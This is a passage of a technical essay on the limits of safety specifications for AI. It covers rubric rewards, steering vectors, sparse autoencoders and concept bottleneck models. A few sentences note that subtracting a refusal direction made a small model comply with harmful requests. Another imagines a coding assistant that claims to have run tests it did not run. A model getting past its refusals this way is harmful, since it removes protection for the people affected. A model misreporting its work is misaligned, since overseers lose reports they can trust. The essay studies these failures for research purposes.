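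But multiplying verdicts can't separate responses A and C, and the same paper also has evidence that criteria were missing. Before any training, the researchers edited the base model's answers and measured how the reward changed, on a scale of 100. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised the weighted sum by 0.3, because no criterion forbade it. When the original criteria were grouped, the same edit lowered the reward by only 1.4, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The penalty reached 5.8 only with the rewritten groups, which included new sentences about what counts as failure.

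Adding a single criterion to the weighted sum recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as the 8.9 from grouping. That criterion covers almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so the gain is probably larger than an ordinary new criterion would produce. Still, combining the two changes worked better than either alone, which suggests that both faults were present. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered only about 3 of the 11 points lost on a similar measure.

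Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, also treat the two faults separately. They gave every aspect of quality in a rubric equal influence, regardless of how many criteria it had, and raised their model's average late-training score on a chat benchmark from 67.4 to 72.5. They note that this balancing can't recover aspects the rubric leaves out, and they use a model of people's overall preferences to look for those.

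A cleaner test would have the judge decide each criterion separately, and would then train one model on the sum of those verdicts and another on their grouped products. In the existing experiment, the judge read each group together and gave a single verdict, so it may simply have become stricter. In the new test, any difference between the two models would come from how the verdicts are combined.

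Physicians could then compare responses to the same prompt that received identical verdicts. If they often rated one response much higher than the other, those pairs would be collisions, and the rubric would be missing something. Physicians are preferable to model judges because the models can disagree sharply. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared answers to science questions without a rubric. In the pairs where each had a consistent preference, one judge preferred the base model's answer 1.2% of the time and the other 90.3%.

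### Do general criteria for necessity and accuracy help?

If nobody can list every mistake, a developer might add a few sentences broad enough to cover most of them. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, added two criteria to every rubric: every part of the response should be necessary, and every claim should be correct and supported. They used the same base model and medical collection as Mahmoud and colleagues.

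The table shows coverage, the weighted share of criteria met, and precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. GPT-5.4 graded the responses.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to base model | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
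| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Same two qualities, judged by sentence | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| Same, with necessity based on the rubric | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two added sentences barely helped. One likely reason is that a yes/no verdict on the whole response is too coarse. A response with five unnecessary sentences fails the first criterion just as one with 50 does, so cutting 45 of the 50 doesn't change the verdict. The two criteria also compete with about two dozen others in a typical rubric.

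The last two rows use the same qualities as a separate precision score. The judge assesses each sentence, and the reward combines precision P with coverage C as

2PC / (P + C).

A response with a coverage of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 scores 0.32, while a simple average would give it 0.5. However, when Ryu and colleagues trained a model on the simple average, its precision was 55.3%, slightly higher than with this formula, but its coverage fell to 26.2%. So a sum can discourage padding if it includes a graded measure of padding and gives it enough weight.

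The remedy still depends on the judge. On 40 test responses, the training judge's verdicts correlated with those of three stronger models at 0.70 for factual correctness, but only 0.53 for necessity. Ryu and colleagues therefore used the rubric to determine necessity in their final version, counting a sentence as necessary only if it contributes enough to meeting the listed criteria.

In their medical test, this version raised rated safety to 6.06, compared with 5.46 for the base model and 4.98 for the standard rubric. But it can make an omission in the rubric more harmful. If the rubric leaves out a dangerous drug interaction, a correct warning about it counts as unnecessary and lowers the precision score, whereas under the standard rubric the warning would earn nothing.

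General criteria such as correctness and necessity also can't replace a specific prohibition. Accurate, concise instructions for making a poison meet both criteria when someone asks for them, so a rubric needs a specific criterion to rule them out.

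## Can a new requirement always be found inside a neural network's activations?

A large neural network computes far more than any list of features or criteria that people write down, so its activations may already contain what a new safety requirement depends on. Lang and Forré's proposal to use activations as features relies on this. But the tools for finding a concept in the activations can miss one that the network clearly has, and the most popular tool returns an answer even when there is nothing to find.

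### Concepts as directions

Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In most current models, each layer adds its result to a running vector h for each token:

h after layer ℓ = h before layer ℓ + output of layer ℓ

Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and its h has 2,304 numbers. After the last layer, a matrix U turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

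According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction u in this space, and u·h measures how strongly the concept is present. If the hypothesis held for a new requirement, the missing feature would be u·h, and the developer would only have to find u. In Gemma-2-2B, only 2,304 directions can be perpendicular to each other, but far more can be nearly perpendicular, so a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions.

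Braun (2025) reports in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that researchers have found directions in activations for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and that adding them to the activations changes a model's behaviour accordingly. But Braun considers the strong claim that all concepts are represented as directions "almost certainly false". Some concepts lie along curves, and some directions are entangled. In one earlier study, steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

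### A recipe that always returns a vector

Suppose a developer wants a model to state medical doses only when it gives a source. The usual way to make a steering vector is to collect some answers with sources and some without, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the averages:

v = (average activation with sources) − (average activation without sources)

When the model is in use, h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength.

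Subtracting the average activations of two sets of texts gives a vector even when no concept separates the sets. Suppose someone splits 100 unrelated texts at random into two sets of 50. The averages will differ by chance. If a typical activation lies a distance D from the overall average, and each set has n texts, the difference has a length of about D√(2/n), which is 0.2D for n = 50. Many methods then rescale the vector to a fixed length, which removes the one visible sign that it was weak, its short length.

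A random split would fail a stability check. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun compared vectors computed from small samples with one computed from 500 pairs of examples, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For most behaviours, 100 pairs were enough for a similarity above 0.9. With random labels, 100 pairs would give about 0.45, and it would be that high only because those pairs are among the 500.

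But a vector can be stable and still represent the wrong thing. Suppose the answers with sources are also 40 words longer on average, and the network represents length along a direction u but doesn't represent sources at all. Apart from noise, the recipe returns 40u, a vector for length, and more examples only make that estimate more precise. Adding the vector makes the model write longer answers, which tend to mention more sources, so the developer's test may even show an improvement. Length is then a proxy feature inside the network, much as the laptop was for the cup robot.

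### A vector for the wrong thing

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found a confound of this kind in practice. They asked models whether a statement follows from a premise or contradicts it. For example, "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", and "Alice is married to Alice" contradicts "Alice is married to Bob". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answered that every statement follows, so it recognised none of the 4,957 contradictions. On the largest version of the dataset, 12 of the 18 models tested recognised fewer than 1% of contradictions.

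The researchers built a steering vector from the difference between the model's average activations in successful and failed cases. Success coincided almost perfectly with the label the model gave, so the vector could capture a preference for one label instead of an understanding of contradiction. They then added the vector in two settings.

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
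| Contradictions, vector added only here | 0% | 100% |
| Rules the model had already mastered | 99.6% | 40.4% |

In the second row, the model now labeled correct conclusions as contradictions in 298 cases, so the repair in the first row is not as complete as it looks. On three other reasoning benchmarks, the vector had the same effect as directly raising the output score of the "contradiction" label. Another linear method, which uses the direction in which the activations vary most, did little better, scoring 44.2% on the mastered rules.

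Developers often check for side effects by testing unrelated tasks, such as trivia questions. Yuan and Vlachos point out that this can't reveal a preference for the word "contradiction", because nobody answers trivia with it. Tests on the mastered rules reveal it because those rules allow the same two answers and the model already gets them right. For the dose example, a comparable test would add the vector on prompts where the model already gives short answers with sources, and check whether those answers get longer.

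### Vectors that work only some of the time

Steering is unreliable even with carefully matched examples. Braun tested it on Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older model, using questions with two answers, one of which showed the target behaviour. The 36 behaviours included a preference for small immediate rewards and a willingness to manipulate people. On average across all behaviours, steering shifted the model's answers in the intended direction, but it made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

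Steering worked better when the example pairs all differed in roughly the same direction. It also worked better when the two sets of activations lay further apart along v, as measured by

d′ = |difference between the two averages| / typical spread within each set.

Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave similarly unreliable results. Braun concludes that a single added direction is too simple to approximate many behaviours.

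For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, the two sets overlapped along v, but a trained linear classifier still separated them. This separation is no evidence that the network represents the behaviour along a different direction, because the classifier was tested on the same 1,000 activations it was trained on. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, and with more dimensions than points, a linear classifier can separate the points under almost any labelling, including a random one.

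Detecting a concept also doesn't guarantee control over it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that, in several combinations of model and concept, a direction points towards examples of the concept and distinguishes them well from others, yet adding it suppresses the concept and subtracting it promotes the concept. A developer who subtracted a direction that detects unsourced doses, in order to reduce them, could end up with more.

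### Three regimes

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tries to predict when steering will work before anyone attempts it. The method uses prompts with one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of", and computes two scores at every layer.

- The linear score applies the model's own output matrix U to the activation h at that layer, as if it were the last one. It is the share of prompts for which the right answer gets the highest score. This requires no training.
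- The nonlinear score first corrects the activation with a small neural network f, so that h becomes h + f(h), and then applies U. The researcher trains f on 80% of the prompts.

Since Gemma-2-2B chooses among about 256,000 tokens, guessing would score close to zero. The two scores define three regimes.

| Regime | Linear score | Nonlinear score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not represented | Low | Low | No steering method can work |
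| Represented but not linearly readable | Low | High | The difference of averages fails, but a nonlinear method might work |
| Linearly readable | High | High | The difference of averages works |

Sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" pass through the second regime. In Gemma-2-2B, the nonlinear score is already 0.91 at layer 5, but the linear score stays at zero until about layer 18. Many people steer at the middle layer by default, but adding a steering vector there, at layer 13, has no effect. Adding one at late layers works well.

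The output step is roughly linear, so adding v to h adds approximately Uv to the token scores. The vector can raise the probability of "Europe" only if Uv gives "Europe" a high score. A linear score well above zero suggests that the network represents the concept in a form the output step can use.

To compare concepts fairly, Billa wrote sets of prompts that each have two possible answers, similar templates and about the same number of examples per answer. The following results are for Gemma-2-2B.

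| Answers | Highest linear score | Largest rise in the target's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.41 | 0.198 |
| metal / wood | 0.38 | 0.167 |
| even / odd | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| solid / liquid | 0.21 | 0.146 |
| fast / slow | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| dangerous / safe | 0.00 | 0.001 |

The rank correlation between the two columns over 24 such concepts was 0.86 for this model and ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. (A rank correlation of 1 means both columns rank the concepts in the same order.) On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the probability of the target continent by 0.77.

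The paper mainly contrasts continent with parity (even or odd), but its scores for parity conflict. The introduction gives parity a linear score of 0.02, which would mean the method correctly predicts that parity can't be steered. The full results give 0.27, higher than the score for solid and liquid, and the discussion treats parity as a failure of the measure. Parity's steering vector ranks the word "odd" below 13,000th among all tokens, whereas the target for continent ranks third. The measure can therefore give a concept a promising score even when the concept's steering vector doesn't work.

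### How far does the prediction carry?

Part of the correlation comes from concepts that score almost zero in both columns. Among concepts with a linear score above 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.52 for Gemma-2-2B but remains 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B. Billa also tested five families that were more varied, such as arithmetic, geography and analogies, and among these the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. Billa attributes this to differences in the number of possible answers and the wording of the prompts. A real safety requirement would also differ from the controlled concepts in these ways, so the same thresholds cannot be relied on for it.

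All 24 concepts also have single-token answers, whereas a requirement like "Give doses only with a source" doesn't correspond to any one word. The paper does include a test on longer responses. Subtracting a refusal direction at layer 13 made Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, while doing so at layer 0 changed nothing. Across layers, steering worked better where harmful and harmless prompts were easier to tell apart. But how easily the prompts can be told apart is a different measure from the linear score, and the test covered only one behaviour.

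The zero for "dangerous / safe" means that, for these prompts, the output matrix never ranked the right one of those two words first at any layer. The model may still have a concept of danger, since a model that leaned towards "risky" or "harmful" would get the same score. Model size also matters. In one family of models, the number of concepts with a linear score above 0.1 rose from 5 of 23 to 9 of 23 as the models grew from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa also cites Sofroniew and colleagues, who found directions for 171 emotion concepts in the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these directions affect its behaviour.

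The label "linearly readable" also has a narrow meaning, since it refers only to the model's own output matrix. A trained linear probe, which may use any direction, distinguished the target answers from the others with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including the first. Billa dismisses this result because a probe can separate any two groups in 2,304 dimensions, but that would only explain accuracy on training examples. This accuracy was cross-validated, so it was measured on prompts the probe hadn't learned from. The probe more likely succeeded at early layers because activations there still closely reflect the prompt's words, which predict the answer. Although the probe could detect the target answers at these layers, steering there had no effect.

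### Can no method work in the first regime?

The evidence doesn't support Billa's strongest claim, that no method can steer a concept the network doesn't represent. A low nonlinear score means that one small network, trained on a few hundred prompts, failed to turn the activation into the right word. A better probe or more data might succeed. The score also describes only one layer, and a concept absent at layer 5 may be present at layer 20, after the layers in between have computed it.

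Steering can add information that wasn't already in the activations. As Braun describes, Subramani and colleagues (2022) started from random vectors and adjusted them until GPT-2 wrote sentences chosen by the researchers. This worked almost perfectly, and the information came from the target sentences. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model had to treat the codename "City 12345" as London. Subtracting the codename's activations from London's gives a vector that works well when added to the codename's activations at early layers.

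For a safety requirement, however, a weaker version of the claim holds. If two situations produce the same activations h at the chosen layer, adding a steering vector v gives the same result, h + αv, for both, whatever v is. The two situations therefore collide when the activations are used as features. A steering vector can make a model cite sources all the time, but it can't create the information needed to decide when a source is necessary. That information has to come from another layer, another token, or the input.

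### Different vectors, same behaviour

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that passing every test and making the model behave as intended doesn't show that a steering vector is the network's direction for a concept, because many other vectors would have passed the same tests.

For small changes, the effect of steering on the output scores is approximately linear:

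scores after steering ≈ scores before + αJv

The matrix J describes how each score responds to each activation. Suppose there is a vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, so that moving along it leaves the scores unchanged. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

and v + v₀ has the same effect as v. So does v + 2v₀, and so on without limit. Behaviour alone can't show which of them is the concept.

Because J changes with the prompt, this is a safety problem as well as a problem of interpretation. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and its tendency to cite a source is h₁ on ordinary questions but h₁ + h₂ on questions about children. Adding either (1, 0) or (1, −3) to the activations raises the tendency by 1 on ordinary questions. On questions about children, adding (1, 0) still raises it by 1, but adding (1, −3) lowers it by 2. A developer who tests only ordinary questions can't tell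 the two vectors apart.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested for such vectors in two open models. They steered each model towards five traits (formality, politeness, positive sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), then added a random direction perpendicular to each steering vector and measured the traits with automatic classifiers. With ten random directions per trait, the average difference was 0.12 standard deviations for one model and 0.13 for the other, where anything below 0.2 is usually considered negligible.

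This test is weaker than it looks, because the random directions had a length of 1 and may have been too short to matter next to v. When the researchers added a random direction as long as v, the output scores changed 54% to 105% as much as they had with v itself, so the outputs were clearly not the same. In another test, the difference for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attributed to noisy classifiers.

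Their comparison of two ways to compute a vector is more convincing. The first took the difference between averages, and the second took the direction in which the activations varied most. Across ten combinations of trait and model, the cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, so they pointed in very different directions. But the measured traits never differed by more than 0.25 standard deviations.

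Other studies found the same pattern. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, vectors learned through training had very low similarity to the obvious vector for the concept, and retraining from a different random start gave noticeably different vectors. Braun's seven types of prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. Steering can still be useful, but a developer needs other evidence before treating a vector as a feature for the requirement, such as tests in which the requirement and the suspected confounds predict opposite results.

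### A dictionary of directions

A steering vector requires the developer to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels to learn its dictionary, and approximates each activation x as a sum of a few entries:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_N(x)d_N

Here dᵢ is the direction of entry i, fᵢ(x) is how active that entry is, and b is a constant vector. An encoder computes each fᵢ(x) as a weighted sum of the activations and replaces negative results with zero. Training minimises

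(squared reconstruction error) + λ · (total activity of the entries).

The second term penalizes using many entries at once, which encourages each entry to stand for something specific. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry and try to describe what those texts have in common. SAEs can also suggest concepts that nobody was looking for, but a developer with a known requirement first wants to know whether there is an entry for it.

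A rare concept may not get its own dictionary entry. Suppose a dedicated entry would reduce the training loss by 1 each time its concept appears. The average reduction per token is 0.000001 for a concept that appears once per million tokens, and a thousand times smaller for one that appears once per billion. If the dictionary has a limited number of entries, training favours common concepts, however dangerous the rare ones are.

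### The London boroughs

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) is the best-known test of how complete such a dictionary is. It trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The model could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet the paper found entries for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary.

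To search for an entry, they gave the model a short text mentioning the concept and took the five entries most active on its last token. A language model described what each entry responds to, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. An entry that ranked below fifth or had a poor description would have counted as missing, so the true coverage may have been somewhat higher.

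Templeton and colleagues also measured how a concept's chance of having a dictionary entry depends on its frequency, using 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts almost always had an entry, while rare ones usually didn't. The chance was even at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of live entries, meaning those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the largest dictionary's entries were dead, leaving roughly 12 million live ones, so a concept had about an even chance of an entry in that dictionary if it appeared a little less than once per 12 million tokens.

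This fits a simple model of how often concepts occur. If the nth most common concept has a frequency of c/n, a dictionary with room for N concepts covers those with a frequency of at least c/N, so covering concepts ten times rarer takes ten times as many entries. Templeton and colleagues estimate that capturing a concept found once per billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live entries, and that the training data would have to grow in proportion.

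The activations can contain information that has no entry of its own in the dictionary. For example, an entry for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A developer who knew which entries to combine could then write the requirement in terms of them. The information could also be in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so they left up to 35% unexplained.

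### More entries or better-chosen ones?

In a later paper, *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) describe a way to capture rare concepts with less compute. They continued training an existing dictionary of 16,384 entries on text from a single field. For physics, they used a sample of about 9,200 tokens to find 13.9 million related tokens in a general collection of web pages. The resulting dictionary covered a clearly larger share of rare physics terms than one trained further on general text.

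This works because a concept's frequency depends on the text. A concept that appears once per billion tokens on the web might appear once per 100,000 tokens in toxicology papers. By the rule above, an SAE trained on those papers would need around 100,000 live entries instead of a billion.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried a training objective that gives more weight to badly reconstructed tokens. Instead of the average loss, it minimises

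(1/t) · log(average of e^(t · loss)).

Suppose 99 tokens have a loss of 1 and one rare token has a loss of 10. The rare token's gradient gets 1% of the total weight in an ordinary average and about 99% with t = 1. The researchers found that this objective improved the detection of rare concepts but gave less precise control over individual ones.

Both methods can raise the chance that a rare safety concept gets an entry, but specialised training requires somebody to suspect which field the concept belongs to, so that they know to collect, for example, toxicology papers.

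Another drawback of making the dictionary larger is that some of the added entries may subdivide a familiar concept instead of covering a new one. Of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of dictionary size on image models. They found the entries that best matched human labels, such as "striped belly" for a bird. Then they created pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, such as a plain or striped belly, and checked whether the matched entries switched on or off as they should. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less accurately when the attribute changed. Medium-sized dictionaries gave the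 best balance. An entry that matches a label may therefore track something that appears with the concept instead of the concept itself, which is the same confound that affects steering vectors.

### Concepts that no single entry holds

Frequency doesn't explain every gap. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues studied concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as temperature, colour, years and days of the week. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for such a concept lie along a curve or surface, called a manifold. The days of the week, for instance, form a loop.

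If the loop were an ideal circle, the seven days would be evenly spaced, about 51 degrees apart, and two numbers would give the position of any day. An SAE can represent the loop with a small group of entries that are used together for every day, or with one entry for Wednesday, another for Thursday, and so on.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on this model and found that they did neither cleanly. The SAEs spread each curve across many partly redundant entries and needed more entries to reconstruct it than it had dimensions. To represent years, most SAEs used some entries that responded to the last digit and others that carried information about the decade, but no single entry stood for the year.

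This also explains why steering with one entry can go wrong. On the idealised circle, adding the direction for Wednesday to an activation for Monday at equal strength produces an activation that points exactly at Tuesday but is about 25% longer than any normal activation for a day. In the real model, moving along the curve instead, from the average activation for one day to the average for the next, changed the answers smoothly.

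Many safety requirements involve quantities of this kind, such as the size of a dose, a person's age or how certain a claim is. A larger dictionary might only cut the curve into smaller pieces. Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for groups of entries that together describe the curve. In one test, grouping entries by whether they tend to activate together or exclude each other recovered the known curves for temperature and colour, and revealed an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers call this grouping a workaround, because entries that respond to several concepts make the groups unreliable.

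A search may therefore find no entry for "age" for at least three reasons: the concept is too rare for the dictionary, it is spread over several entries, or the network doesn't represent it. Only the last is a gap in the network.

### Does the network lack the concept, or does the tool?

The researchers could check whether the model had information about the London boroughs by prompting it to list them. Its output included them all, so the gap was in the SAE's dictionary. The same check works for any concept that a model can demonstrate in its answers, and it takes far less compute than training a larger SAE.

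A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because a network may have information that it doesn't use. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct failed to recognise any contradiction, but when Yuan and Vlachos trained linear probes on its early layers to predict which questions it would get right, the probes were wrong only 0.75% of the time. Since the model failed on the contradictions and almost nowhere else, the probes were in effect separating contradictions from valid conclusions. They may have relied on wording, though, because each type of question followed its own template, and some templates had obvious cues, such as the repeated name in "Alice is married to Alice".

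Testing the probe on data with the confound reversed would help to decide. In the dose example, a developer could train a probe on long answers with sources and short ones without, then test it on short answers with sources and long ones without. If it still identifies the answers with sources, the activations contain information about sources beyond length. If it fails, the probe may have learned length because that was the easier pattern, and a probe trained on all four combinations might succeed. Repeated failures with different layers, probes and data make it more likely that the network lacks the concept but can't prove it.

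A new requirement provably can't be found in the activations when the input lacks the information needed to check it. In a network without randomness, identical inputs produce identical activations at every layer. Suppose a judge model sees only a coding assistant's final message and has to check whether the assistant really ran its tests. The assistant could write the same message either way, so a better probe or a larger dictionary would not help. The developer would have to give the judge more information, such as the log of the commands the assistant ran.

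## What happens when safety rules are written over a fixed list of concepts?

The directions in a network's activations have no labels, so a developer has to find the right one before writing a rule about it. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) avoids this search by predicting a list of named concepts and basing its output on those predictions. People can read the predictions, correct them and write rules over them. But the rules can't refer to anything missing from the list, and training can change what the listed concepts mean.

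### How a concept bottleneck works

A CBM has two parts. A concept detector turns an input x, such as a photograph, into k scores between 0 and 1:

c(x) = (c₁(x), …, cₖ(x))

A second model f, often just a weighted sum, turns the scores into a decision f(c(x)). *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that detects dots and streaks in a picture of a patient's skin and uses them to predict whether the patient has melanoma.

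The training data contain the true concepts and the right decision for every example. Developers can train the two parts separately, or jointly by minimising

decision loss + λ · (concept loss),

where λ sets how much accurate concepts count.

If the detector finds streaks on clear skin, a doctor can set that score to 0, and f then recalculates the decision. Researchers call this correction an intervention. It is one of the main attractions of CBMs, because the doctor can fix a mistake without retraining anything. Experiments usually simulate the doctor by inserting the true concept labels.

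Developers also use this design to control AI agents. A language model answers a fixed list of questions about the situation, and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether the agent may take its next action. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that such a system is a CBM whose concepts are the questions.

### Rules can only use what is on the list

A safety rule over concepts can take the form g(c(x)) ≤ 0. Suppose a kitchen robot has the concepts "person within reach", "holding a knife" and "arm moving". The rule "never move a knife near a person" becomes

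c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − 2 ≤ 0,

which fails only when all three concepts are 1.

g either allows all inputs with the same concept values or forbids them all. If the list includes "person" but not "child", a rule that stops the arm for children also stops it for adults.

Stopping for everyone may be acceptable, since it protects children and only takes extra time. A stricter rule like this is an option whenever some listed concept covers all the dangerous cases, but not when the danger has no effect on any listed concept. For example, if no concept responds to a pan of hot oil, a kitchen with the pan has the same concept values as one without it. A rule that keeps the robot's arm still in the first kitchen also keeps it still in the second, so the robot becomes useless.

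The same limit applies in safe reinforcement learning, where a shield is a program that checks an agent's chosen action and returns a safe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to build a shield:

1. The user writes a safety property and sets the probability with which it must hold.
2. The user reduces the environment to an abstraction that keeps only the features relevant to that property.
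3. A program computes the risk of each action in the abstraction.
4. While the agent runs, the shield uses these risks to choose safe actions.

Dropping features makes the computation feasible. But if the property concerns only cups and laptops, the abstraction leaves out where people are. Adding "keep the cup away from people" then requires a new abstraction as well as a new property.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its shield keeps the probability of breaking the property below a chosen limit. The theorem takes the abstraction and the property's basic statements as given, so it does not cover hazards outside them. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the abstraction in existing shields as "fixed and assumed correct" and calls this a key limitation.

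Learning the constraint from data doesn't remove the limit. In the robot control method that *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) describes, the developer still chooses the form of g, and the method finds only its parameters. The constraint must hold at every step of each safe demonstration and fail at some step of each unsafe motion. The method treats a simulated motion as unsafe if it has a lower cost-function value than the demonstration, since the demonstrator would otherwise have chosen it.

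Suppose a demonstrator takes a detour around a person, and g depends only on the cup's position. The method has to rule out the shorter path as unsafe, so it may forbid the part of the table where the person stood. If other demonstrations pass safely through that area, no parameters fit and the search fails, which at least makes the problem visible.

### How leakage hides a missing concept

Suppose developers want the kitchen robot to slow down for adults and stop for children, but don't add "child" to the list. Joint training can still produce the right decisions through leakage, which means that the concept predictions carry information beyond the named concepts. It could happen like this:

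1. The correct label for "person" is 1 for adults and children alike, but the correct decisions differ.
2. The detector gives adults a score of 0.99 and children 0.90. This raises the usual concept loss by only about 0.1 per child, which is a small price when λ is small.
3. The second model learns to stop at 0.90 and slow down at 0.99.

| Scene | Score for "person" | Rounded | Decision | Decision after someone confirms the true value |
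|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.01 | 0 | Full speed | Full speed |
| Adult | 0.99 | 1 | Slow down | Slow down |
| Child | 0.90 | 1 | Stop | Slow down |

The rounded concepts and the decisions are both 100% accurate. But if a supervisor confirms that the child is a person, the score changes from 0.90 to 1, and the robot starts treating the child as an adult.

A rule over the rounded concepts still can't separate children from adults, although a rule over the raw scores could, such as "stop if the score for 'person' is between 0.5 and 0.95". But nobody would guess this rule from the concept's name, and retraining could reverse which scores correspond to children and which to adults.

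Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this kind of leakage for each concept as

I(score; decision)/H(decision) − I(true concept; decision)/H(decision),

with negative results counted as 0. H is the uncertainty about the decision, and I is how much of it the score or concept removes. Suppose half the scenes are empty, a quarter contain an adult and a quarter contain a child. The decision then has 1.5 bits of uncertainty. The true concept removes 1 bit and the score removes all 1.5, so the leakage is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33.

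They also trained pairs of models that looked equally good on ordinary tests. Two models for images of 3D shapes were both 100% accurate on the concepts and on the task. Correcting every concept left the first model's task accuracy at 100% but reduced the second's to about 33%. The models differed only in λ, the weight given to learning the concepts during training, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The concept list was complete, so weak training on the concepts is enough to cause leakage. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

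Swapping parts between models trained on the same concepts can also expose leakage. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) swapped concept detectors between models using pictures of coloured shapes. At λ = 0.01, the models were right 99.6% of the time with their own detectors and 20.5% with each other's. The models' concept predictions matched the true labels only 51.6% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would.

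At λ = 1, the exchange did not lower accuracy. On bird photographs with 112 concepts, it lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point, so leakage this severe is not inevitable. A test of concept accuracy would also have caught the detectors that did no better than chance, but not the second 3D-shapes model, whose concepts were all correct after rounding.

### A correct rule over the wrong concepts

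A system can also learn the wrong meaning for a concept because its training task never requires it to tell that concept apart from another. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a car that learns concepts while following the rule "stop for a pedestrian or a red light". The car may learn to report pedestrians as red lights, since both require it to stop. Its developers later add an exception that lets it proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians.

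| On the road | Reported pedestrian | Reported red light | Original rule | Rule in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | Go | Go |
| Red light | No | Yes | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian | No | Yes | Stop | Go (wrong) |

The new rule is sensible, and the car applies it correctly to the concepts it has. It drives at the pedestrian because its "pedestrian" concept no longer corresponds to actual pedestrians. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) notes that a car like this can be perfectly accurate and obey its original rule, so training for accurate decisions alone can't prevent the mistake.

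Formal methods have the same problem if they take their concepts from such a detector. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) gives formal verification as an example. A proof that the car never proceeds when "pedestrian" is 1 would be valid, but it wouldn't protect a pedestrian the detector misses.

### Robots with unfamiliar feet

In most real datasets, nobody knows exactly which concepts are missing. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of pictures of fictional robots. Each robot belongs to one of two types, depending on its body parts. One of these parts is the foot, which is either pointy or flat, and each shape has five subtypes.

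The training pictures contained only six of the ten subtypes. An annotator who saw only these pictures might list the six subtypes as separate concepts instead of the general concept "pointy". In the test pictures, 40% of the robots had one of the other four subtypes. All six foot concepts are false for these robots, so the concepts can't distinguish a pointy foot from a flat one.

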